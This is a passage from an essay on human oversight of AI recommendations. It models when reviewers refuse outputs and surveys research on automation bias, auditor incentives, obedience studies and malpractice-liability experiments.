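Now suppose that 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors and that she sorts them quite well. Of these outputs, 900 look fine to her, and 1% of those are wrong. Another 70 look doubtful, and 30% of those are wrong. The last 30 look bad, and two-thirds of those are wrong. If *dL* is 10, how she uses this knowledge depends on *c* and *f*.

| *c* | *f* | She refuses if *q* is above | Outputs refused | Errors among those approved |
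|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 100 | 9 of 900 (1.0%) |
| 1 | 5 | 0.40 | 30 | 30 of 970 (3.1%) |
| 6 | 5 | 0.73 | 0 | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) |

She is equally skilled and attentive in every row. In the last row, she recognises the 30 outputs that look bad but approves them anyway, so the same errors get through as would with no review.

If *c* is at least as large as *dL*, she never refuses, even when she is certain the decision is wrong. Suppose she would lose 100 if an error were traced back to her, but people trace only one in 50, so *dL* is 2. If she loses 3 by refusing, she will approve a denial she knows is wrong. This is a real danger in claims review because people wrongly denied care may never complain.

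By contrast, the loss from a mistaken refusal, *f*, can't stop a reviewer from refusing once she is certain enough, however large it is, provided *c* is zero. In one example from *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022), a judge decides whether to jail or release a defendant after seeing an algorithm's recommendation, and suffers an extra loss if she goes against it and is wrong. She may fear an audit or a public backlash, or she may simply feel a mistake more keenly when she has departed from the default. With *c* at zero, the formula above is equivalent to the paper's. If both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1, she goes against the recommendation whenever she thinks it more likely wrong than right. If a mistake made against the recommendation carries an extra loss of 3, she does so only when she is at least 80% sure it is wrong.

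McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this fear increases agreement with the algorithm and makes decisions worse, because judges make less use of what they know and the algorithm doesn't. In some settings, any recommendation leads to worse results than none. They suggest having the algorithm give fewer of the recommendations that people are afraid to overrule, or answer "don't know" in uncertain cases. The insurer could show its nurses a summary of each doubtful file without a recommendation. With nothing to overrule, the nurses would be less afraid of being wrong, but reading the file would take just as long.

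*A Theory of Yes Men* (1993), by the economist Canice Prendergast, explains how employers can create *f* without meaning to. An employer who cannot directly measure whether a worker's report is right may compare it with the manager's opinion. This gives the worker a reason to investigate, because the truth is a fairly good guide to what a well-informed manager will think. But it also gives her a reason to shade her report towards what she guesses the manager believes. In Prendergast's model, the employer therefore has to trade effort against honesty. An insurer that judges nurses by how rarely they override an AI system's recommendations puts the system in the manager's place. The nurse can see the recommendation on her screen and does not have to guess it, so rewarding agreement gives her no reason to investigate.

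### What more blame does

After a scandal, an employer may be tempted to punish reviewers more severely for the errors they approve. In the second row of the table, the reviewer refuses 30 outputs, 20 wrong and ten correct. If *L* becomes ten times as large, she refuses whenever *q* is above 0.057, which catches 41 errors but also blocks 59 correct outputs. If *L* becomes 100 times as large, she refuses all 1,000 outputs, including the 950 correct ones.

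The heavier blame has added 49 needless refusals to the original ten, and whether that is too many depends on how much they harm other people. Catching 21 more errors may justify sending 49 more sound files to a doctor, but it may not justify holding back 49 more urgent prescriptions. Ideally, the reviewer's own losses would be in proportion to the losses for everyone affected, so that she would refuse at about the right point. By contrast, an employer that makes her a moral crumple zone keeps *c* and *f* high, because refusals slow the work down, and relies on a large *L* to show that it takes errors seriously.

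She can also respond to blame by opening the file. Suppose the effort of reading it counts as a loss of *e* to her, and reading tells her for certain whether the output is wrong. Before reading, she knows only that one in 20 outputs is wrong. With *c* at 1, *f* at 5 and *dL* at 10, she loses 0.5 on average if she approves without reading. If she reads and refuses only the wrong outputs, she loses *e* plus 0.05 on average, so she reads only if *e* is below 0.45. With ten times the blame, she loses 5 on average if she approves without reading, so reading is worthwhile for any *e* below 4.95.

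More blame therefore makes her more willing to read, but only up to a point. Refusing everything unread leaves her 5.75 worse off per output, however severe the blame, so she will never read when *e* is above 5.70. For someone who relies on the system, *e* may be far higher than that. An employee asked to approve code in a language he could not read would first have to learn it. Otherwise he would approve every step if the blame were light and refuse every step if it were heavy, and nobody could learn anything about the code from either answer. He would need training or a colleague who can read the code. The model does not replace the trials researchers have run on how people behave when a checker has more or less to lose.

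The model also leaves out conscience, loyalty and professional pride. Many people hate to let a serious mistake through, even if nobody will trace it to them. If this troubles the reviewer as much as a loss of 20, adding 20 to *dL* lowers the point at which she refuses, in the last row of the table, from 0.73 to 0.31. She then stops the 30 outputs that look bad, at a personal loss of at least 6 each. Loyalty could push her either way, depending on whether she feels it towards the patients, her employer, or colleagues who would have to pick up her unfinished files. Pride may make her unwilling to put her name to work she has not checked. An employer who relies on such motives makes its most scrupulous staff bear the losses from its oversight, and they may leave.

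Finally, the model takes *q* as given, whereas a reviewer with automation bias would put it too low.

### What other people can learn from an approval

The patient's family and the regulator don't know about these downsides, so they can judge an approval only by how often the reviewer approves correct outputs and how often she approves incorrect ones.

If 50 of another 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves 98% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones will approve 941 in total, and ten of those (about 1.1%) will be wrong. A reviewer who approves 99.5% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones will approve about 990, and 45 of those (about 4.5%) will be wrong. Without a reviewer, 5% of the outputs would be wrong.

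When a reviewer approves an output, the odds that it is wrong are multiplied by the share of wrong outputs she approves divided by the share of right outputs she approves. This factor is about 0.2 for the careful reviewer, so her approval lowers the odds of an error from one wrong output for every 19 right ones to about one for every 93. For the other reviewer the factor is about 0.9, so the odds fall only to one for every 21.

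A reviewer's overall approval rate is a poor substitute for these two rates. Suppose the developers improve the system until only five outputs in 1,000 are wrong, and a reviewer passes 99.5% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. She approves about 991 outputs, one of them wrong. The careless reviewer of the older system approved about 990, 45 of them wrong. Both reviewers would look like rubber stamps by Wagner's last sign. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make the same point about real organisations in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*: if people approve most outputs unchanged, the system may be very good or the review may be a formality.

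Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. They recommend testing that capacity directly, by checking how long reviews take, whether reviewers can see the primary evidence, and how many seeded errors (known mistakes that testers put among the real outputs) they catch. Unlike an ordinary approval log, seeded errors can show how often a reviewer approves wrong outputs.

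An organisation would need to run the test under normal working conditions and repeat it as the system changes. A nurse who catches four out of five seeded errors on a quiet morning with no quota may catch far fewer when she has 80 files to finish. She can also become less watchful as the system improves. Sterz and colleagues note that people reasonably turn their attention elsewhere when a system has long been reliable, so a catch rate measured on last year's system may overstate the share of errors she catches with this year's.

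## Experiments on people who follow wrong advice from machines

Laboratory researchers have used seeded errors since at least the early 1990s. They give people a task and a machine that helps with it, make the machine give wrong advice at known moments, and count how often people follow that advice. Some also have a second group do the task without help, to learn what people would have got right on their own.

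### From the cockpit to the clinic

The early experiments tested pilots. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of the pilots shut it down, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Only a quarter of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 2026).

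In 1999, Skitka and colleagues gave students a simplified flight task, with or without an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed, students who had it did worse than students who had only the gauges. Those with the aid missed events it didn't announce (errors of omission) and followed its advice when it contradicted gauges that were always correct (errors of commission). Mosier and Skitka thought both kinds of error happened because people saved effort by letting the machine's cues replace their own search for information.

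In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished complacency from automation bias. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, typically by someone who has other tasks to attend to. Automation bias leads to errors of omission or commission when people make decisions with an imperfect aid. A claims nurse who stops opening files after months of good summaries is complacent, while one who accepts a particular denial without looking for evidence against it shows automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. They also found more automation bias when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis, which is a concern for an insurer whose system recommends denials.

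### Experts and known errors

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when a system breaks down. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in tests, but they had edited its advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

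Participants classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly, but only 58% of the last ten. The system was wrong about all of the last ten, so participants were correct only when they disagreed with it, and they accepted about 42% of its wrong answers. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

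Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the advice. Their unaided accuracy did not decline over the four blocks, and from the second block on it was higher than participants' accuracy with the advice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two ways to define successful oversight: the person and the system together do better than the system alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. From the second block on, the doctors met only the first definition. It is unusual for a system's accuracy to collapse within 40 recordings, though a subtler failure might well be harder to notice.

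In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used an error that was much easier to find. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested score of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of its five answers right or wrong. The fair score was 8 in one version, which had four right answers, and 2 in the other, which had one. They told some teachers that the suggested score came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grader.

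When the suggested score was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair score on average. Teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up about 0.3 points (22%) further away. When the suggested score was too high, the supposed source made no detectable difference, so teachers deferred most to the AI grader when its mistake hurt the student.

A teacher who left the score alone would have been three points off, and even those correcting a colleague closed only about half that gap on average, so much of the shortfall had nothing to do with AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the extra deference to a belief that the algorithm was competent, but they measured that belief after the teachers had graded, and on average the teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague. The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under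 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The estimates for these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so it is too early to conclude that teachers who are confident with technology are worse reviewers.

Following wrong advice can also prevent people from discovering that it is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI system had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was false, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

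The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of those with the unfavourable one. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at about 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, on a scale where the correct answer was 50. With real patients, the difference in treatment would have meant about five fewer recoveries among the 30 with the unfavourable label. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on any patient, and the physicians did not realise this.

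These physicians at least saw an outcome for every patient, including those they left untreated, which a claims reviewer seldom does.

### Reasons, warnings and judging first

The obvious remedy for over-reliance is to have the system explain its recommendations. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, using 48 real entries to a global health competition. Their 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 non-experts, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute) decided which entries should advance. One group worked alone, a second saw recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and a third saw GPT-4's recommendations with reasons.

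Over 3,002 decisions, the reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve their decisions. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that recommendations without reasons did improve decisions, and that evaluators who read the reasons were less likely to challenge wrong advice. Lane and colleagues link the result to the mental load of screening many entries quickly. A nurse with 80 files a day works under a similar load, and the half-page summary on her screen functions much like a set of reasons.

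Explanations may do some good and some harm at the same time. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people classified prices and sometimes gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one. Explanations directly made this less common. But they also made the system seem more competent and more responsible for the result, and people who saw it that way gave up correct answers more often. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes a study of skin images, with both primary care physicians and laypeople, in which explanations could also do harm in some situations.

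People may not want to know the reasons for an AI system's advice. In *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (2026), Rand describes an experiment in which participants played lending officers and considered real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to learn why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, particularly when their own money was at stake.

Warnings have worked better, but not consistently. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. The correct diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. An imaginary AI system gave advice on 60 pictures and was wrong on the ten that had one particular 60:40 mix of colours. The table gives the share of those ten that people also got wrong.

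| Experiment | What people were told | Wrong on the ten pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| 2 (198 people online) | No warning | about 30% |
| | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% |
| 3 (243 people online) | No warning | 35% |
| | Same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% |
| | Same warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

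In the first experiment, students who read that 20% of the advice was wrong made fewer than half as many errors as those who read nothing about its accuracy. The difference was statistically clear only in the second half of the assisted task, by which time the uninformed students were following the system more. Students who read that 80% of the advice was correct had the same information but seemed to benefit less, though the difference between the two informed groups could be due to chance.

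The general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third, although the wording and task were the same. It may have had a delayed benefit. After the researchers switched the system off, people who had worked with it kept making its mistake, on 24% of such pictures if they had not been warned and 15% if they had. That difference was not statistically significant.

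In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people with AI advice said they had noticed errors in it, and they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. They still accepted about a third of the AI's wrong answers, so ignorance of the system's faults does not explain these results. Reviewers who are warned that some recommendations are wrong still do not know which ones to doubt.

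The unwarned people in that experiment had much the same results as the doctors on Schlicker and colleagues' two tests. The system alone was wrong on 17% of the 60 pictures. People using it were wrong on about 6.5%, so their review removed more than half of its errors, but people who never saw its advice were wrong on only about 3%. An organisation that replaced its staff's own judgement with staff approval of such a system would make about twice as many errors, and could still truthfully report that human review had made the system much safer.

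The third remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues had found that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce over-reliance. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help their doctors, but it did not. On the last ten heart sounds, the doctors who judged first were right 52% of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, this is only weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does not support the idea that judging first helps.

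Doctors who judged first had already listened to the recording and reached a view, so inattention cannot be the whole explanation. Their confidence in their own unaided answers fell faster than their trust in the system, even though those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led the doctors to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

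Judging first might still be worth the extra time if the organisation keeps the first answers. The doctors' unaided accuracy held steady while the system deteriorated, so their first answers would have disagreed with it more and more often. Someone comparing the two sets of answers could have noticed the malfunction that most of the doctors missed. Judging first may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

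None of the experiments compares all three remedies on one task, so the percentages do not give a strict ranking. Stating the error rate has the most encouraging result, though it comes from a single experiment with students. Giving reasons has the most worrying results, because it can make people more likely to approve without making their approval better informed. A link to the page with the physiotherapist's note would let the claims nurse check the recommendation, while a fluent argument for denial would mostly encourage her to agree.

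### People who reject good advice

People also ignore machines that are right. On the first ten heart sounds, participants would have scored 90% by copying the system, but they scored 81%. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

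They also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. If a radiologist and an AI system both base their judgment on the same shadow on an X-ray, the radiologist counts that evidence twice by taking the system's agreement as separate confirmation. A claims nurse makes a similar mistake by reading the system's summary, finding the denial reasonable, and then feeling reassured that the system recommends it too.

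Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to discount a machine's advice, often after seeing it make an error. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that research on automation bias seldom mentions algorithm aversion, and that evidence of both should make people wary of claiming that everyone over-relies on machines.

Both tendencies appeared in the heart-sound experiment, where participants overruled the system too often when it was good and too seldom when it was useless. Telling them to trust it less would have worsened the first problem, and telling them to trust it more would have worsened the second, because a uniform change in trust does not help a reviewer tell wrong outputs from right ones. Vicente and Matute's warnings did not seem to make participants reject good advice, since warned participants did about as well as unwarned ones on pictures where the advice was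 correct.

### Whether following the machine is a mistake

If a system is usually right, following it may be sensible. Suppose it is right in 95% of yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer judging alone is right in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 decisions, they will disagree 230 times. The system will be right in 190 of those cases and the reviewer in 40. If she wants to be right as often as possible and cannot investigate further, she should follow the system every time, even when its output looks wrong to her.

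If the system's accuracy drops to 60%, they will disagree 440 times, and she will be right in 320 of those cases. She should then trust herself, but only if she knows about the drop. Most of the heart-sound participants did not notice when their system's accuracy dropped.

Philosophers disagree about whether the word "bias" already implies an error. Jovchevski and colleagues describe one view on which biases are neutral, often indispensable mechanisms for coping with uncertainty. On another view, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine standard of correctness. Explanations of automation bias divide similarly. Mosier and Skitka explain it as a by-product of saving mental effort, while others attribute it to overtrust, meaning more trust than the system's reliability justifies.

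Jovchevski and colleagues accept part of each account and distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without checking readily available evidence against it. They compare this to negligence. In the strong form, she knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They think this is wrong for a different reason, because she hands over a judgement she has a duty to make herself when the stakes are high.

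For Jovchevski and colleagues, either form of automation bias requires contrary evidence that the person could have used, so they exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. The claims nurse had six minutes for a 240-page file, so on this account she may not have shown automation bias, and the fault would lie with whoever set the quota. They reason similarly about the Israeli military's Lavender system, which produced lists of targets that analysts sometimes reportedly approved within seconds. If the analysts had no time to verify a target, they call that wrongful use of the system, not automation bias.

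The defence that people were rational to follow the machine works for the first ten heart sounds, where deferring would have produced more correct diagnoses. It fails for the cell pictures, because people without the system got 96% of the critical ones right by looking at the colours, and for the teachers, who had the correct answers marked on the page.

Even where the defence justifies the reviewer's choice, it does not justify the organisation's reliance on her approval, because the organisation would get the same decisions without her. The duty to exercise judgement that Jovchevski and colleagues describe is easiest to defend here, since the people who asked for her approval presumably wanted an opinion that could differ from the machine's.

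### Participants with nothing to lose

Most people in these studies risked nothing by disagreeing. The heart-sound participants were volunteers. Goulas and colleagues gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey, and Vicente and Matute paid their online participants about £1.30 for roughly a quarter of an hour's work. No participant had a manager counting how often they overrode the advice. In the earlier model's terms, the penalty for refusing was close to zero, so people accepted wrong advice because they misjudged how likely it was to be wrong or did not make the effort to check.

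The participants had little to lose whether they approved a wrong answer or rejected it, so reviewers with jobs to protect may have higher or lower error rates. An employee who expects someone to trace mistakes back to her may check more carefully than an anonymous volunteer, while one who fears losing shifts may approve an output that she knows is wrong.

The law may make it riskier for doctors to disagree with an AI system in practice than in the laboratory. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who depart from an AI system's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. In the heart-sound experiment, a doctor who wrongly overruled the system only added an error to the study's data.

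## Experiments that change what a checker stands to lose

To find out whether dependence changes what people approve, researchers have to vary what a checker stands to lose while keeping the work the same. A few experiments do this or come close. They are the closest available to a causal test of dependence, although most don't involve AI. The best one is about factory pollution in India.

### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

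Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an environmental auditor. For most plants, the auditor is a private firm, which measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement.

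The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to be placed under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

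The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, paying them about 24,000 rupees on average. That was less than the measurements should have cost, so some auditors were probably not taking them all. Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked a sample of these plants, without having warned the auditors that this might happen.

For soot and dust in boiler smoke, auditors hired by the plants reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, with 73% just below it. The engineers found 59% of the same plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new rules, that figure was 23 percentage points, or about 80%, lower.

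Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more violations at the plants that did not pay them. The new rules therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. The firms also had the skill to measure pollution, since they measured it well enough when someone other than the plant was paying.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a clean report lowered the odds of a violation. Where plants hired the auditor, about 44% of the engineers' readings were over the limit. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, those hired by plants passed about 65% of violations, and those assigned under the new rules passed about 14%. A clean report therefore lowered the odds of a violation by only about a third when the plant had hired the auditor, and by about six-sevenths when the auditor was assigned.

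Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Plants slightly over the limit had less reason to cut their pollution.

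The trial cannot show which of the new rules made the difference, because every plant in the treated group got all of them. The sample was too small to test each rule separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. An auditor paid a higher fee could keep the extra money, or pass it back to the plant, if nobody rechecked his readings. Rechecking would do less if plants could still choose auditors with a reputation for leniency. Some evidence suggests that individual rules mattered. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, and recently rechecked audit firms became more accurate even at plants under the old rules. But the researchers did not randomise either change, so something else may have caused these results.

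Under the new rules, auditors needed fees as much as before, but a plant could no longer reward a favourable report or punish an unfavourable one. The old system had allowed this, even though it barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and threatened to strike off auditors who filed false reports. Laux's proposal to rotate AI auditors would have the same problem if the companies they audited could still choose the next auditor.

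Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. The comparison with claims review also has limits, because a nurse who skims a summary is doing something much milder than inventing a pollution reading, which is fraud. She may also be less able than the auditors to find the truth when she wants to.

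### A doctor's order by telephone

In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues reported a hospital experiment that seems at first to show how hard it is for a dependent person to refuse. A stranger calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum dose on the label. Hospital rules forbade nurses to give medicine on a telephone order, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the nurses moved to give the drug, which was really a sugar pill, before a hidden observer stopped them.

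The nurses said afterwards that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. This suggests that nurses had a lot to lose by refusing. But about half of those who obeyed had not noticed the overdose, and the others assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Hofling did not vary what the nurses stood to lose, so his study can't show that fear of doctors made them obey.

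In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with a similar order. This time the caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital. The drug was Valium, which the nurses knew, and they could consult colleagues. Only two prepared to give the overdose.

Most of these nurses refused, even though they still worked under doctors who could make their lives unpleasant. They could judge the dose themselves and ask a colleague if unsure. This suggests that Hofling's nurses obeyed at least partly because they could not check the order. The evidence is only suggestive, because Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, both groups were small, and attitudes to doctors may have shifted in the decade between the studies.

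People who can check an order do not always refuse a wrong one. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 simulation in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave a wrong drug order to 48 teams resuscitating a child, and 24 of the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order when the actor was more domineering, but the researchers did not control his manner, so it may not have been the cause.

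A heavy workload may do less to stop people from challenging a superior than one would expect. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* tested whether a heavy mental load would stop students from challenging a senior doctor who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. Simply Psychology reports that 38 of 59 students challenged him directly, and that those under the heavier load did so more often. However, the students could see the doctor failing regardless of their load, whereas a claims nurse with too little time may never see the mistake.

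Hofling's study also included 33 nurses and student nurses who only read about the telephone call, and 31 of them said they would have refused. This was a separate group, mostly students, so the comparison with the nurses who took the call is imperfect. Still, if an insurer asked its staff whether they would refuse a bad recommendation, they would probably overstate how often they would.

### Having to justify a decision

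Other researchers have tried to make people more careful by holding them accountable, which means leading them to expect to have to justify their actions. This threat is milder than losing a fee, but these experiments do involve automation.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots in a simulator with automated aids that sometimes failed. Imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference. Those who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

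Two years later, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick got a more encouraging result with students on a simplified flight task. Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both omission and commission. The results may differ because professional pilots, unlike students, already expect to answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's demand adds little.

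The same may be true of licensed nurses. If so, telling them that they are responsible for their approvals would change little. It also matters what they are accountable for, since the students did better when they were accountable for accuracy, and the insurer's nurses have a quota that holds them accountable for speed.

Wilkins points out in a thesis on accountability and automation that most accountability research has studied people dealing with other people. Researchers know much less about how people behave when they have to justify overruling a machine.

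### Paying people to decide for themselves

A few recent experiments use money. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with a simple model of why a sensible person might copy an AI system that is less accurate than she is. Suppose the system is right with probability *A*, and she would be right with probability *H* if she worked the answer out herself, at an effort that feels to her like losing *e*. If she gains *r* for a right answer and loses *p* for a wrong one, she does best to accept the system's answer whenever

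*A* ≥ *H* − *e* / (*r* + *p*).

A checker might earn six pence for a right answer, lose nothing for a wrong one, and find the effort of working out her own answer as unpleasant as losing one penny. She will then copy the system unless she is at least 17 percentage points more likely to be right than it is. If a right answer earns her 60 pence, the advantage she needs falls to less than two points. People can therefore rely too much on a system even when they know exactly how good it is.

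To test a remedy, Holstein and colleagues gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. Each picture came with an AI system's answer and its level of confidence. Participants could accept the answer or solve the picture themselves. One group earned six pence for every correct answer, however they reached it. A second earned three pence for every correct answer, plus three more if they had solved the picture themselves. A third earned three pence for every correct answer, plus six more if they had solved the picture themselves and the system was unsure. Participants in all three groups could earn at most £1.80 each.

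| Bonus for solving the picture oneself | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | Correct on all pictures | Correct on pictures where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 17% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| On every picture | 13% | 45% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Only where the AI was unsure | 20% | 32% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The bonus on every picture made people look much more independent, but they were slightly less accurate. Many had chosen to solve a picture and then given the system's answer. Some of them must have worked it out and agreed, but others said they had made no real effort and only wanted the bonus. An insurer that paid its nurses for opening the file would risk the same result, because it would have a record of the opened files but wouldn't know how many the nurses had read.

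The targeted bonus did better, raising accuracy by about seven percentage points on the pictures where people usually beat the system, but by only one point overall. It also increased participants' mental load, and they got through fewer pictures. The method depends on the system's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. In the nurse's case, the system would have needed low confidence about the stroke patient, even though its summary had left out his falls.

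Paying raters for accuracy does not always make them more accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment that offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six judgements and got at least 80% right. The bonus did not improve their overall accuracy, with or without AI help. The same paper cites earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which higher payments did reduce over-reliance. Money can make people try harder, but it can't help much if they are already trying or have no way to find the right answer.

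### What jurors blame doctors for

Doctors who disagree with an AI system can lose a good deal if a patient sues. Researchers have tried to measure how much in several experiments where members of the public act as jurors in an invented malpractice case.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) gave about 2,000 American adults, serving as mock jurors, a story in which a doctor received advice from an AI system and then made a decision that harmed the patient. The system recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. When the system recommended the standard treatment, jurors were more lenient towards a doctor who followed the advice. They showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected a recommendation for an unusual treatment and gave the standard one.

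A doctor who wanted only to avoid blame would therefore have a reason to follow standard advice from an AI system even when she thought it wrong for the patient. But Stremitzer told Relias Media, in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, that doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still not follow it, because they could prevent harm. This is good advice, partly because an unharmed patient has little reason to sue, but it will reassure a doctor only if she is fairly confident in her own judgment.

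Later studies looked at radiologists who miss something on a scan. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes a 2025 experiment led by Michael Bernstein in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. Half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI system had also missed the bleed, and considerably more did when the system had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, but in the second she also disagreed with a correct AI finding.

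The experiment also suggests an easy way to reduce that blame. When both the radiologist and the system had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they had been told how often the system was wrong about scans it marked clear. Jurors apparently forgive the person working with a system more readily when they know that it makes mistakes.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a follow-up, published in March 2026, in which the radiologist again missed a bleed that the system had flagged. The patient then received a stroke drug that made the bleeding worse, and suffered permanent injury. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in her duty in the version where she looked at the scan once, after the system's alert, compared with 53% in the version where she read it first without the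 system and then again with its result.

The second reading had changed nothing for the patient. It may be worth doing for other reasons, but the doctors in the heart-sound experiment did no better when they judged first. A hospital could have a good legal reason to require two readings even if the second never caught an error, because the record would show careful oversight and jurors would believe it.

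These studies measure how people assign blame after reading a short story, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and most complaints never reach a jury. The studies don't show that doctors change their decisions because of what jurors might think. The earlier model of when refusing is worth it assumes that a person can face an extra penalty for being wrong after going against the machine's advice, and the studies do support that assumption.

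### The missing experiment

None of these researchers changed a real employee's pay, workload or standing for refusing an AI system's output, and nobody else seems to have published such a trial. The Gujarat trial changed a real financial relationship but didn't involve an AI system, and the picture experiment used an AI system with participants who had no jobs to protect. A trial that combined an AI system with a real financial relationship could be fairly simple.

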